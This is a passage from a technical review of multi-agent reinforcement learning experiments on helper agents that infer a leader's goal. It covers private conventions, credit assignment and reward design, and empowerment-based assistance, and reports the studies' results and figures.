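In another version, each agent could see only one cell in every direction, and all the objects lay around the edge of the grid, so a helper that stayed in the middle would lose sight of the leader. The trained helpers moved with the leader until its actions revealed the goal, then went off to collect objects on their own. The pairs earned 4.7, of which the helper contributed 1.9. The helpers' movements show that they sought information, but Woodward and colleagues reported no score for a leader alone in this version, so the scores don't show how much the pair gained from it.

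In a further experiment, the helper did something like asking a question. A small L-shaped corridor contained one object, and in half of the tasks the helper could see whether the object was good. Signalling every time was therefore wasteful for the leader, because each of its moves carried a penalty of 0.1. When the helper didn't know whether the object was good, it moved into the leader's view. The leader then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the object was good.

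The pair earned 0.4 on average, with 0.5 from the helper and −0.1 from the leader's movement. If half the objects are good, 0.5 is the most the helper can earn. With a leader that never moved, the helper could earn a reward only in tasks where it already knew the answer, and the pair would earn 0.25. The exchange therefore gained the pair more than the leader lost by moving, as the theory of asking predicts. But the agents trained on all eight possible tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether the exchange would work in an unfamiliar corridor.

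### Unstable training and a trial with ten people

In the last experiment, the agents saw the grid as colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and collected either lemons or plums. Training became unreliable, and with the original method, 75% of runs collapsed to a joint reward below 0.1.

Part of the problem was credit assignment. Each network had to predict the joint reward without seeing the other agent's actions, so a helper might stand still and receive 1 because the leader had just picked a plum. Woodward and colleagues therefore trained a single estimate for the pair:

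Q(both agents) ≈ V(shared situation) + A(leader's action) + A(helper's action)

V estimates how good the situation is for the pair, and each A estimates how far one agent's action falls short of its best action. The agents need the shared part only during training. Afterwards, each agent takes the action with the highest value of its own A.

The sum is an approximation because it treats the effects of the two actions as separate. If both agents head for the same plum, one of the trips is wasted, and a sum of separate scores can't represent that. With the new method, 64% of runs still failed, so it takes about 28 attempts to get ten runs that last.

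Ten people who didn't know the research then took the leader's place, each with a different trained helper. Each person played ten practice games with the helper and ten alone, then 20 of each in random order. Their average score rose from 3.8 alone to 4.2 with the helper. The artificial leaders' average had risen from 3.9 to 4.6, so people gained a little over half as much.

In 12% of the games with people, the helper collected only the wrong fruit. The published averages imply a score of roughly 0.5 in those games, far below what people achieved alone. The average in the remaining games was 4.7, statistically the same as for the pairs trained together. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the helpers had difficulty inferring the goal, but coordinated with people as well as with artificial leaders once they had the right one. This comparison slightly favors the games with people, because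 it leaves out the worst of them but keeps every game with the artificial leaders.

Woodward and colleagues also told the participants in the instructions that the helper didn't know which fruit to collect and had to learn it from them. An ordinary user might not have this advantage, so the trial shows only that helpers can learn from people who know they are teaching.

### Learning from recordings first

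Joint training needs the leader to be available for a very large number of episodes, so Keurulainen and colleagues looked for a way to use recordings of the leader instead. They used four types of leader, each with one goal. The leaders learned to navigate the grid before the helper existed and received no information about it.

The helper first watches the opening four steps of four episodes, in which the same leader walks through different layouts without help. It then sees the leader in a new layout and decides once whether to open a shortcut through the wall. Each of the leader's steps carries a penalty of 1, and so does opening the wall, so a shortcut must save more than one step to be worthwhile.

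The helper's network condenses what it has watched into just two numbers. It has no recurrent memory and simply averages over steps and episodes. A second part of the network combines the two numbers with the new layout to make the decision. Keurulainen and colleagues trained the first part in three ways:

- **No pre-training.** The whole network learned from the reward for helping. The two numbers came to form separate clusters for the four goals, although nobody had told the network what the goals were. The mean return was −4.66.
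- **Predicting actions.** The first part learned from recordings to predict the leader's next action, and the helper then learned to help. The mean return was −4.59.
- **Predicting goals.** The first part learned from recordings labelled with the leader's goal. The mean return was again −4.59.

All three versions did better than the helper that hadn't watched the leader. The final score was only slightly higher with pre-training, and the difference was about as large as the variation between runs without it. Pre-training's clearer benefits were faster learning and more consistent results across the eight runs of each version.

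Predicting actions worked as well as predicting goals, which is useful because recordings of behaviour are much easier to get than recordings labelled with the goal. A related technique works in teams without a fixed helper. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents that also learned to predict their teammates' movements and rewards performed better in pursuit games and simulated football.

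Even after pre-training, the helper needed 60,000 updates with a batch size of 256 to learn when to open the wall, although it makes only one yes-or-no decision. This much practice is easy to arrange with simulated leaders but impossible with a person.

### From two goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

The helpers in the experiments by Woodward and colleagues had to distinguish between two goals, while those in the experiments by Keurulainen and colleagues had to distinguish between four. *AssistanceZero* lists the work of Woodward and colleagues among its small-scale forerunners. It uses a building game based on Minecraft, in which the leader wants a particular house out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible ones. The helper sees which blocks the leader places and breaks, but not the plan for the house.

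Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tried the direct approach of training a helper with a recurrent network and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but it failed. The helper built 0% of the house, and the simulated leader needed 203 building actions, compared with 200 alone. They argue that the blocks an untrained helper places are nearly always wrong and each wrong block lowers the reward by 1, so the helper first learns to do nothing. Adding a training signal for placing correct blocks and rewarding the helper only for its own actions raised its share of the house to 7%.

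Separating prediction from action worked much better. The AssistanceZero network has one output that predicts which block belongs at each location and another that predicts the leader's next action. During training, the program compares the first prediction with the real plan, much as Keurulainen and colleagues used labelled goals. A search procedure then uses both predictions to test sequences of actions before choosing one. This helper built 27% of the house and reduced the leader's actions to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra calculation during the game.

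Other researchers have replaced the learned memory with explicit inference. In the household simulations of *NOPA*, a neural network proposes possible goals and the helper discards those that don't fit the leader's actions. When the leader picks up a fork, the helper infers with high confidence that the leader is setting a table for at least one person. If the helper later infers that it has fetched too much, it can put the extra objects back.

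Explicit inference makes the helper's reasoning easier to inspect, but the designer has to decide what counts as evidence. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) warns about a helper that treats its own behaviour as evidence of the leader's goal. Such a helper could notice that it has not yet moved, infer that the leader's goal requires no help, and continue to do nothing.

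Timing is difficult with either approach. In a block-building task in *MindZero* (2026), a helper that infers the goal late has little time to help, while one that commits too early may have to undo its work.

### Private conventions

The main weakness of training two agents together is that they can develop a code that nobody else knows. Suppose, in the corridor with two doors, one pair uses a step to the left to mean the left door and another pair uses it to mean the right door. Both pairs open the correct door every time, but if they swap helpers, they fail every time. The joint reward is the same for either code, so a pair learns one or the other by chance.

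Woodward and colleagues found such habits in their own agents. In the experiment with the one-cell view, both members of a pair tended to make the same first move, but the direction differed between training runs. A leader and a helper from different runs could therefore step in opposite directions and immediately lose sight of each other. In the corridor, the leader didn't react when a helper entered its view late in the episode, so the meaning of the helper's "question" depended on the time. Woodward and colleagues suggest starting the agents at different points in the episode to prevent this, and training each helper with a population of leaders to prevent private habits more generally.

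Researchers call the general problem of cooperating with a new partner without practicing together zero-shot coordination, a term from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) tabulated the results for each pair of policies and found distinct clusters that worked well within themselves and badly with the rest.

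Receivers can do much worse with senders they didn't train with. Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, trained five pairs in which a sender used one of ten actions to communicate one of five messages. Receivers understood their own partner 97% of the time and other senders 15% of the time. With other senders, they would have done better by ignoring the signals and always guessing the most common message, which would have been right 44% of the time.

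Success with strangers rose to 58% when each action used a different amount of energy and the agents had an incentive to save energy. The action that uses the least energy then suits the most common message, and pairs can discover this independently. The movement penalties in helper experiments might have a similar effect by giving the leader a reason to prefer short, direct signals, but Woodward and colleagues didn't test their helpers in cross-play with and without the penalty.

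Some tasks leave less room for private codes. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated cars from five separate training runs drove together about as well as cars from the same run. A newer approach, having language models write policies as computer code, avoids most of the drop in performance with unfamiliar partners, even where ordinary training fails. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write policies for a cooperative cooking game and told them the policies must work with independently written partners. Across six kitchens, conventionally trained agents scored 145 to 195 with their own partners and −81 to 40 with agents from other runs. Policies by the model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 to 231 with their own partners and 130 to 218 with those from other runs. Chirra and colleagues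 note that what the models learned before the experiment may give them common ground, as a shared culture does for people.

Training agents to avoid conventions is only a partial solution. According to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), these agents fail with partners that use special conventions, and people use many such conventions.

In the approach of Keurulainen and colleagues, the leaders never adapt to the helper, so the two cannot develop a private code, but the leaders also never learn to signal. A helper can still overfit to the artificial leaders it trained with. *AssistanceZero* compares several such leaders with five people who built houses in the same game. After five minutes, a leader trained purely by reward had finished 96% of its house and the people 42%. Leaders of this kind also predicted people's individual actions much less accurately than models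 trained to imitate people. A helper that has only watched such efficient builders may misread a person who pauses, wanders or changes a wall halfway through.

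## Experiments on reward design

A helper that receives the leader's reward has the right objective but may learn very slowly. The leader often succeeds without help and sometimes fails with it, so one episode is weak evidence of whether the helper was useful. Several groups have therefore changed the helper's training reward or the episodes it trains on.

### How many episodes it takes to notice help

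Suppose the leader succeeds in 60% of episodes alone and in 90% with help, and the helper receives 1 for each success. To discover that helping is worthwhile, the learning algorithm has to compare average rewards with and without help. With n episodes of each kind, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is:

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) / n]

The true difference of 0.3 reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, when n is about 15. If help only raises the success rate from 0.88 to 0.9, the benefit is 15 times smaller, and reaching the same threshold takes about 2,000 episodes of each kind, more than 130 times as many.

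Both figures are for a helper that either helps or does nothing for a whole episode. In practice, the helper takes dozens of actions, and a reward at the end doesn't show which of them mattered. If the leader is learning too, its success rate can rise for reasons unrelated to the helper.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A difference reward pays an agent only for what its action changed:

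D = R(what both agents did) − R(the same, but with the helper's action replaced by a default)

In the corridor with two doors, the helper's default action could be waiting. If the helper opens the correct door and the leader gets the apple, D is 1 − 0 = 1, because the leader would have got nothing if the helper had waited. If the door was already open, the leader would have got the apple anyway, so D is 1 − 1 = 0, while the ordinary reward is still 1. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the helper did, so any action that raises D also raises the leader's reward.

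Choosing the default can be awkward. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that avoids this choice by subtracting the average reward over the agent's own policy. A helper that pulls the correct lever 80% of the time receives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a correct pull and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for a wrong one.

Either version requires a known reward formula or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and run it again with a different action. A simulator has a further advantage, because it can repeat the same random events in both runs. If help never turns a success into a failure, the two runs differ only when help made the difference, and the comparison needs far fewer episodes:

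| Success without and with help | Separate episodes, of each kind | Pairs with the same random events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.88 and 0.90 | about 2,000 | about 200 |

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) replayed single steps of a simulated fire with and without one agent's firefighting. The variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger when the two replays had separate random events than when they shared the same ones. With separate events, nearly half of the measurements were negative, although firefighting can never increase the burning in this simulator.

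One-step comparisons miss delayed effects, which matter particularly for helpers. Suppose the helper opens the door with the lever at step 3 and the leader eats the apple at step 8. At step 3 the reward is 0 whether or not the helper pulls the lever, and at step 8 the door is already open whatever the helper does. The helper receives nothing at either step, so the comparison has to run to the end of the episode to credit it for opening the door.

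Castellini and colleagues prove that subtracting the average reduces the noise in each update without changing its expected direction. They assume that the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the agent's current action. This is true for the immediate reward, but an action with delayed effects also changes later situations, and therefore the amounts subtracted in them.

### Paying for progress

A designer can also reward the helper during the episode, for instance whenever the leader gets closer to its apple. Such dense rewards arrive at many steps instead of only at the end, but they can teach the wrong behaviour. If the helper receives 1 for each step the leader takes towards the apple and no penalty for steps away from it, the helper can collect more reward by making the leader walk back and forth than by letting it reach the apple.

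Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the leader's distance from the apple, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

With γ = 1, a step towards the apple adds 1 and a step back subtracts 1, so a round trip adds nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that an extra reward of this form never changes which policy is best, and that no other form guarantees this without further knowledge of the task. The theorem concerns a single agent in a fixed environment, so it covers a helper whose leader no longer learns. The designer must also know the leader's goal during training to calculate the potential, even if the helper never sees that goal.

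### A critic that sees both agents

Many learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and then judge each action by whether the result was better than predicted. A central critic receives information about the whole team that individual agents may lack. The critic is used only in training, so the trained helper still acts only on its own observations. The shared estimate that Woodward and colleagues added to stabilise their fruit-collecting pairs served a similar purpose.

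In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), replacing individual rewards with a team reward in Space Invaders had little effect on MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic. COMA also has a central critic, but uses it to estimate a difference reward, which is the predicted return for the agent's action minus the average prediction over all the actions it could have taken, with its teammates' actions held constant. Because the critic predicts the whole remaining return, COMA can in principle credit the helper for opening a door that becomes useful five steps later.

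*COSAC* (2026) estimates credit in teams whose members act in turn, where an early action changes both the reward and what the later agents do. A helper's action often has value only because it changes what the leader does.

### Four rewards compared in a burning landscape

Moghaddasi compared these remedies using one learning algorithm, MAPPO. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire that spreads randomly over a 64-by-64 grid of cells. The burn score is the average time that a cell burns, up to a cap, expressed as a percentage. Moghaddasi ran training eight times with each reward, then tested every trained team on the same 30 new fires.

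| What each agent learns from | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Dense reward for treating cells on or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replaying one step | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the others in all eight pairs of matched runs. The dense reward helped less, perhaps because it credits two agents for treating the same cell and rewards work near the fire that saves nothing. One-step replay suits this task because putting out a burning cell has an immediate effect, but it doesn't capture what a firebreak prevents later.

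The critics failed even though they predicted the team's return well, explaining more than 90% of its variation. Moghaddasi replayed individual actions to the end of the episode and found that the critics' credit was 9 to 42 times too large. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Credit is a small difference between two large predictions, so a modest error in either can be larger than the credit itself. In the earlier example, a critic that predicts the leader's chance of success to within 0.05 predicts it well but can't distinguish 0.88 from 0.9.

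Half of the runs with learned credit also got stuck on fixed policies. Removing the limit that caused this did not improve the result. The experiment has no leader, and a helper with one partner has fewer agents that could deserve the credit than a member of a team of eight does. The helper still has to separate its own contribution from what would have happened without its help.

### A baseline for human players

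A person can't replay the same minute of a game without help, so Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used a network to estimate how the person would have done. They worked with *Honor of Kings*, a video game between teams of five, and started from agents that already played at the level of the top 1% of players. Four agents played on a team with one person. The agents were meant to keep winning while also helping the person with four goals taken from a survey of players: getting a high personal score, having spectacular moments, taking part in team fights and collecting resources.

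The simple method added the person's rewards to the agents' own. In training, a simulated player took the person's place, and with these rewards the agents followed it throughout the game. An agent received a reward when its partner scored nearby, even if the agent had not contributed. The team's win rate fell so low that Gao and colleagues did not test this version with people.

For the second version, the researchers first trained a network to predict what the partner would achieve from each situation when paired with the original agents. The new agents then learned from how much more the partner achieved than the network predicted. The rewards and their weights were the same as before, so the improvement came from how training assigned credit.

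Thirty people played with the original agents and the second version without knowing which was which. With the second version, the 15 less skilled players' average number of spectacular moments rose from 0.37 to 0.75 per game, and their participation in team fights rose from 41% to 59%. They did better on all four personal goals than the 15 experts had done with the original agents. But the less skilled players' win rate fell from 34% to 30%, and the experts' fell from 52% to 46.7%. Most participants still preferred the second version. In the survey, they had chosen a high personal score as a goal more often than victory, so the second version did help them by their own standard. A player who cared only about winning would have been better off with the original agents.

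### Penalties for unneeded help

The difference reward for an unnecessary act is zero, so a helper has no reason to perform it or avoid it. A designer may want to discourage such acts. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), a study with 24 participants, people felt less in control when a robot automated more of the task. Performance could stay close to the best possible while people kept their sense of control, so the two aims don't always conflict.

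The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every intervention, as Keurulainen and colleagues did for opening the wall. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses the same form for assistants that help people with limited memory. If the reward for success is 1 and the penalty is 0.05, raising the leader's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 gives an expected net gain of 0.25, while raising it from 0.88 to 0.9 gives a net loss of 0.03. The helper should learn to step in only in the first case. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the leader could have managed alone, so it also discourages help that is necessary but brings only a small gain.

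*Smart Help* makes the penalty for helping depend on the leader's abilities. Its simulated leader makes breakfast, makes coffee or tidies a kitchen, but may be unable to lift heavy things, reach high shelves, or open, close or switch appliances on or off. The helper must infer both the goal and the disability. It receives a reward of 20 per goal and a penalty of 30 for unneeded help, so such help has a net reward of −10. The helper also loses 0.12 for each step, or 0.5 if it attempts something impossible, such as opening an apple, and loses 20 if the task is unfinished.

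These numbers determine how sure the helper should be before it holds back. Let p be the probability that the leader can complete a goal alone. Ignoring the smaller penalties, completing the goal for the leader has an expected value of 20 − 30p, which is positive if p is below two thirds. If the task will remain unfinished unless one of them completes this goal, holding back has an expected value of −20(1 − p), so the helper should act whenever p is below 0.8. The penalty of 30 is larger than the reward of 20, but together they still favour helping when the helper is unsure whether the leader can complete the goal.

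*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues) first trained the helper without the redundancy penalty and added the penalty later. It tested four versions in ten unfamiliar kitchens. Its "necessity" score measures how much of the help the leader needed.

| Training | Task success | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from the start | 0.181 | 0.193 |
| No penalty, first phase only | 0.419 | 0.408 |
| No penalty, both phases | 0.488 | 0.455 |
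| Penalty in the second phase only | 0.483 | 0.498 |

The fair comparison is between the helpers in the last two rows, which had the same amount of training. The penalty raised necessity by 0.043 and left task success almost unchanged. In one example, the leader could not open the microwave. The helper trained without the penalty opened it and later also switched it off, while the helper trained with the penalty opened the door and left the rest to the leader. With the penalty, necessity was 0.090 higher than after the first phase alone, but about half of that increase came from the extra training.

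The evidence for even this small benefit is weak. With 420 test runs per version, the standard error of the difference could be as high as about 0.035, so 0.043 may be little more than one standard error. The necessity score is also hard to interpret. Its published formula counts every failed task as zero, which should keep the score at or below the success rate, but in the last row the score is 0.498 and the success rate is 0.483. The tests also excluded every leader that could finish the task alone, so they don't show whether the helper would interfere with a fully capable leader.

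Introducing the penalty too early was much more clearly harmful. It cut task success from 0.419 to 0.181. In a simpler network without the module for inferring goals and abilities, success fell from 0.267 to 0.067, slightly below that of a helper that acted at random. An untrained helper can't yet tell which goals the leader needs help with, so it may learn to avoid completing any, much like the first helpers in *AssistanceZero*.

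### Rare goals and changing goals

If most leaders want the same thing, a helper gains little average reward by learning what the others want. Suppose 95% of leaders in the corridor want the upper door. A helper that always opens it succeeds 95% of the time, so finding out what each leader wants can raise its success rate by only 0.05. By the earlier calculation, detecting that improvement takes about 76 episodes of each kind. If the leaders' goals are evenly divided, the improvement is 0.5 and four episodes are enough.

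The anonymous report *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023) explored this problem in a small grid world with a wall, two doors and a key. The leader followed a fixed planning procedure. The helper saw a picture of the grid with the leader's goal removed, and its reward was minus the leader's distance from that goal. Over a million training steps, it learned to help, but more slowly than a helper that could see the goal. The published learning curves don't show how much of the improvement came from inferring the goal, since a helper that tried one door after the other might also have shortened the episodes.

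In the next experiment, most goals lay in the top row. To compensate, the program stored earlier starting positions and replayed those with unusual goals more often, leaving the reward unchanged. A variant with a choice-based reward, which depends on the leader's options instead of its success, barely learned. Each success rate below comes from ten test episodes.

| Training | Goals mostly in the top row | Goals mostly in the bottom row |
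|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| With replay of rare cases | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The rise from zero to seven successes in ten is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from six to four on the common side could easily be. The test compared only the best agent from each kind of training, so another training run might give a different result.

The last experiment moved the goal during the episode. The researchers expected that with a fixed goal, the helper might block a corridor to keep a somewhat erratic leader near the goal, and that a moving goal would discourage this. Instead, the helper mostly stood still, especially when the leader was confined to the corridor. The researchers suspected the distance-based reward, which penalizes the helper at every step for the leader's distance from the goal, unlike the rewards of Ng and colleagues, which reward changes in distance. If the leader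 is shut in a corridor and the helper can't affect the distance, every action receives the same penalty, so moving is no better than waiting. The researchers switched to a reward for reaching the goal but did not finish testing it, so it is still unclear whether moving goals make helpers less domineering.

### Help that the other agent cannot see

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies a helpful act that leaves no visible trace. Two agents share a small grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent receives another 1 once both doors are open. To earn this bonus, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the cells immediately around it, so the one that finds the key can't tell whether its partner dropped the key or never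 picked it up.

Unlike a pure helper, these agents have rewards of their own, but learning to drop the key for a partner poses the same problem as learning to open a door for a leader. Dropping the key is rewarded only if the partner then finds it, reaches its door and opens it, which rarely happens early in training. If it happens after 2% of drops, a drop earns 0.02 on average, while dropping the key too soon loses a certain reward of 0.5.

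Malenfant and Richards first tried nine learning methods, including MAPPO and COMA (which use central critics), three methods that learn one value for the team and divide it among the agents, and independent learning. Agents trained with any of the nine opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Those trained with MAPPO learned to open their own door and then kept the key. Those trained with the three value-dividing methods stopped dropping the key altogether.

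Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help, but including each agent's own last action in its next observation did. The agent's memory could then connect the final reward to having dropped the key earlier. With this information, agents trained by a plain policy gradient, which directly makes rewarded actions more probable, succeeded far more often than chance, though erratically. MAPPO, COMA and the one value-dividing method tested still failed. Malenfant and Richards did not fully establish why, but they suspect that the limit PPO places on each update contributes to MAPPO's failure.

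The next experiments added a correction to the plain policy gradient. From each agent's point of view, the value of the collective reward keeps shifting because its partner is learning too. The correction separates the collective reward from the individual one and gives the collective reward an extra term in the update. This term is smaller when the policy is less certain of its final action. The original derivation uses the partner's policy for this scaling, but the version that worked best uses the agent's own. All versions eventually reached fairly high success rates, so the main benefit of the correction was steadier learning. Replacing the partner's policy with the agent's own is reasonable here because both agents have the same best policy, which is usually not true of a leader and a helper with different roles.

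Changing the reward had mixed results. An extra reward for dropping the key after opening the door made the agents learn faster. Penalising them for holding on to the key made them avoid it altogether, since an agent that never picks it up is never penalised. The bonus worked because the designers already knew which act would help. In a less familiar task, a designer may not know this, or even what the leader is trying to achieve.

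## Experiments in which the helper never sees the leader's reward

All the reward schemes above depend on someone knowing what the leader wants, at least during training. When nobody knows, a designer can reward the helper for giving the leader more options. Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed this because agents with very different goals tend to need some of the same things, such as resources, safety and freedom of movement. They rely on Turner and colleagues' proof that, in environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions favour an action that leads to more future states over one that leads to fewer. AI safety researchers usually cite this result as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power. Franzmeyer and colleagues apply it to the leader instead, reasoning that if more options serve most goals, a helper that provides options should help most leaders.

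In the corridor with two doors, a helper with time for both levers would open both doors, and the leader would get its apple every time without the helper inferring its goal. With time for only one lever, the helper would have no reason to prefer either door, because each adds the same space to the leader's range. The leader would succeed half the time, as it would with a helper that guesses. If one door led to a large hall and the other to a cupboard, the helper would open the door to the hall, even when the apple was in the cupboard and the leader was standing in front of it.

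### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues define the leader's choice in three ways. Discrete choice counts states:

DCₙ(s) = number of states the leader can reach from s within n steps

Entropic choice also takes into account how likely the leader is to reach each state. If p(s′) is the probability that the leader is in state s′ after n steps,

ECₙ(s) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′)

This is the entropy of the leader's future state, in bits. It is highest when many states are equally likely. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action:

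IC(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s)

Immediate choice equals entropic choice one step ahead if every action leads to a different state, and it is much easier to calculate because it needs only the leader's policy.

A leader might choose at random between standing still and moving to any free neighbouring cell. It then has two possible actions at the closed end of a narrow corridor and five in the middle of an open space.

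| Measure | Dead end | Open cell |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice, 1 step | 2 | 5 |
| Discrete choice, 3 steps | 4 | 25 |
| Entropic choice, 3 steps | 1.75 bits | 4.25 bits |
| Immediate choice | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |

The measures differ when the leader prefers some actions to others. Suppose the leader moves in one direction 80% of the time in the open cell and takes each of the other four actions 5% of the time. Its discrete choice one step ahead is still 5, but its immediate choice falls to 1.12 bits, barely more than in the dead end. Immediate choice therefore partly measures how undecided the leader is.

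### Leaving out the helper's own movements

A helper that maximised the entropy of the whole state, including its own position, could earn reward by moving at random. If the leader is in the dead end and the helper is in an open space, the helper's random movement adds 2.32 bits to the leader's 1 bit but does not help the leader.

Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the estimate on the helper's actions over the same n steps. With H for entropy, this amounts to a subtraction:

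ECₙ = H(future state and helper's actions) − H(helper's actions)

In the example, subtracting 2.32 bits from 3.32 leaves 1 bit for the leader's choice. The grid experiments simplified the calculation further by assuming that the helper would stand still for the next n steps. The helper recorded how often each state followed each other state and used those frequencies to calculate how much choice the leader had.

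### Choice and empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible value, over all ways of choosing the leader's actions, of

H(future state) − H(future state, given the leader's actions)

The second term removes variety that the leader doesn't control. Suppose a spinning platform throws the leader into one of four cells at random, whatever the leader does. The leader's entropic choice is 2 bits, but its empowerment is zero. The two measures are equal if the leader's actions fully determine what happens and the empowerment calculation uses the leader's actual policy instead of searching for the maximum.

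Choice is a cruder measure than empowerment, but a helper can estimate it by watching states. To estimate empowerment, the helper must know the leader's actions, and the standard version also requires a simulator and a search over action sequences.

### Doors, apples and a game of tag

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helpers on the grid with a door and a switch, using horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper learned to stand on the switch and let the leader through to its apple. It never learned this with a short horizon and the lower discount factor, probably because the space beyond the door was outside the range it counted.

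In a second layout the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. With the higher discount factor, it did so when the horizon was long, but when the horizon was short it stood in the entrance and kept the leader from the apple. Blocking increases the helper's reward at a horizon of one step because, as the table above shows, the helper receives 1.32 bits more per step when the leader is in the open than when it is in a dead end, and nothing for the apple. At a horizon of 12 steps, a leader in the dead end can still reach almost all of this small grid, so blocking the entrance would only reduce the number of cells it can reach.

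The second environment was a foraging game in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader scored 94.3% with a cooperative partner and 4.0% with one that acted at random. Its immediate choice was 55.3% of the maximum with the cooperative partner and 19.1% with the random one. A leader waiting beside an apple has only one sensible action, to keep waiting, so a helper trained on the leader's immediate choice has a reason to end the wait. Over five training runs, such helpers brought the leader about as much reward as helpers trained on the leader's reward.

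In the third environment, three pursuers chased the leader around obstacles while three helpers tried to protect it. The pursuers caught the leader 7.55 times per episode without helpers, about seven times with helpers that received the leader's reward, and fewer than three times with helpers that learned from the leader's immediate choice. These last helpers learned to intercept the pursuers.

This result doesn't mean that choice is a better objective than the leader's reward, because the helpers trained on the leader's reward had learned very little. They did hardly better than no helpers at all. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the leader's reward was too rare, since it came mainly when a pursuer caught the leader, while the choice reward came at every step. With a reward for progress or a difference reward, these helpers might have done as well as the ones trained on choice.

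In a fourth test, which involved no movement, the helper distributed three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which disliked one kind. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 33.6% of the time when the helper distributed at random, 8.1% when it learned from their failures, and 7% to 8% when it learned from their choice.

These helpers had more information about the leader than the phrase "without external rewards" suggests. In the foraging game and in tag, the program calculated immediate choice from the leader's network, which had learned from the leader's reward. In foraging, it converted the leader's estimates of the value of each action into probabilities and calculated the entropy of those probabilities. A helper in the real world would have to estimate the leader's policy from the leader's behaviour, which would add errors that were absent from these experiments. The variant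 that barely learned in the 2023 gridworld study was a small reimplementation of this choice reward.

### Clearing the way for a trapped person

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", had already used empowerment to train helpers. They add it to an ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c × (person's empowerment)

The original reward covers what the designer does know, such as the need to avoid collisions, and the coefficient c sets the weight given to empowerment. On a small grid, the program estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 random movement sequences and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. For continuous movement, it uses the variance of the final positions as a rough substitute.

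In the first experiment, four heavy blocks surround a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the helper can move the blocks. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference over 100 random goals.

| Helper | Success | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% | 2.57 |
| Same, but the true goal is not a candidate | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
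| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference was faster when the list of goals was short and correct. In the failed runs, the helper had put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither agent made progress. A helper that recognised waiting as a sign of a blocked goal could move the block, so part of the failure comes from this method of inference. An empowerment-maximising helper moves the block anyway, because a person with a block beside them has fewer places to go.

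The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A "copilot" could change the player's commands. It received a reward for successful landings but couldn't see the landing site. Twenty people each played 50 games with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also received the empowerment bonus. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the other. The bonus had taught the copilot to slow and steady the craft, which is useful wherever the player wants to land. The survey included seven statements about the copilots, and the only difference that survived correction for multiple comparisons was that people agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

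The result depended on the coefficient. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001. If the value was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, since a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the method on their grids, its success also depended on the horizon. The helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 steps and left the dead end free at horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked for both.

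### Learning to estimate influence

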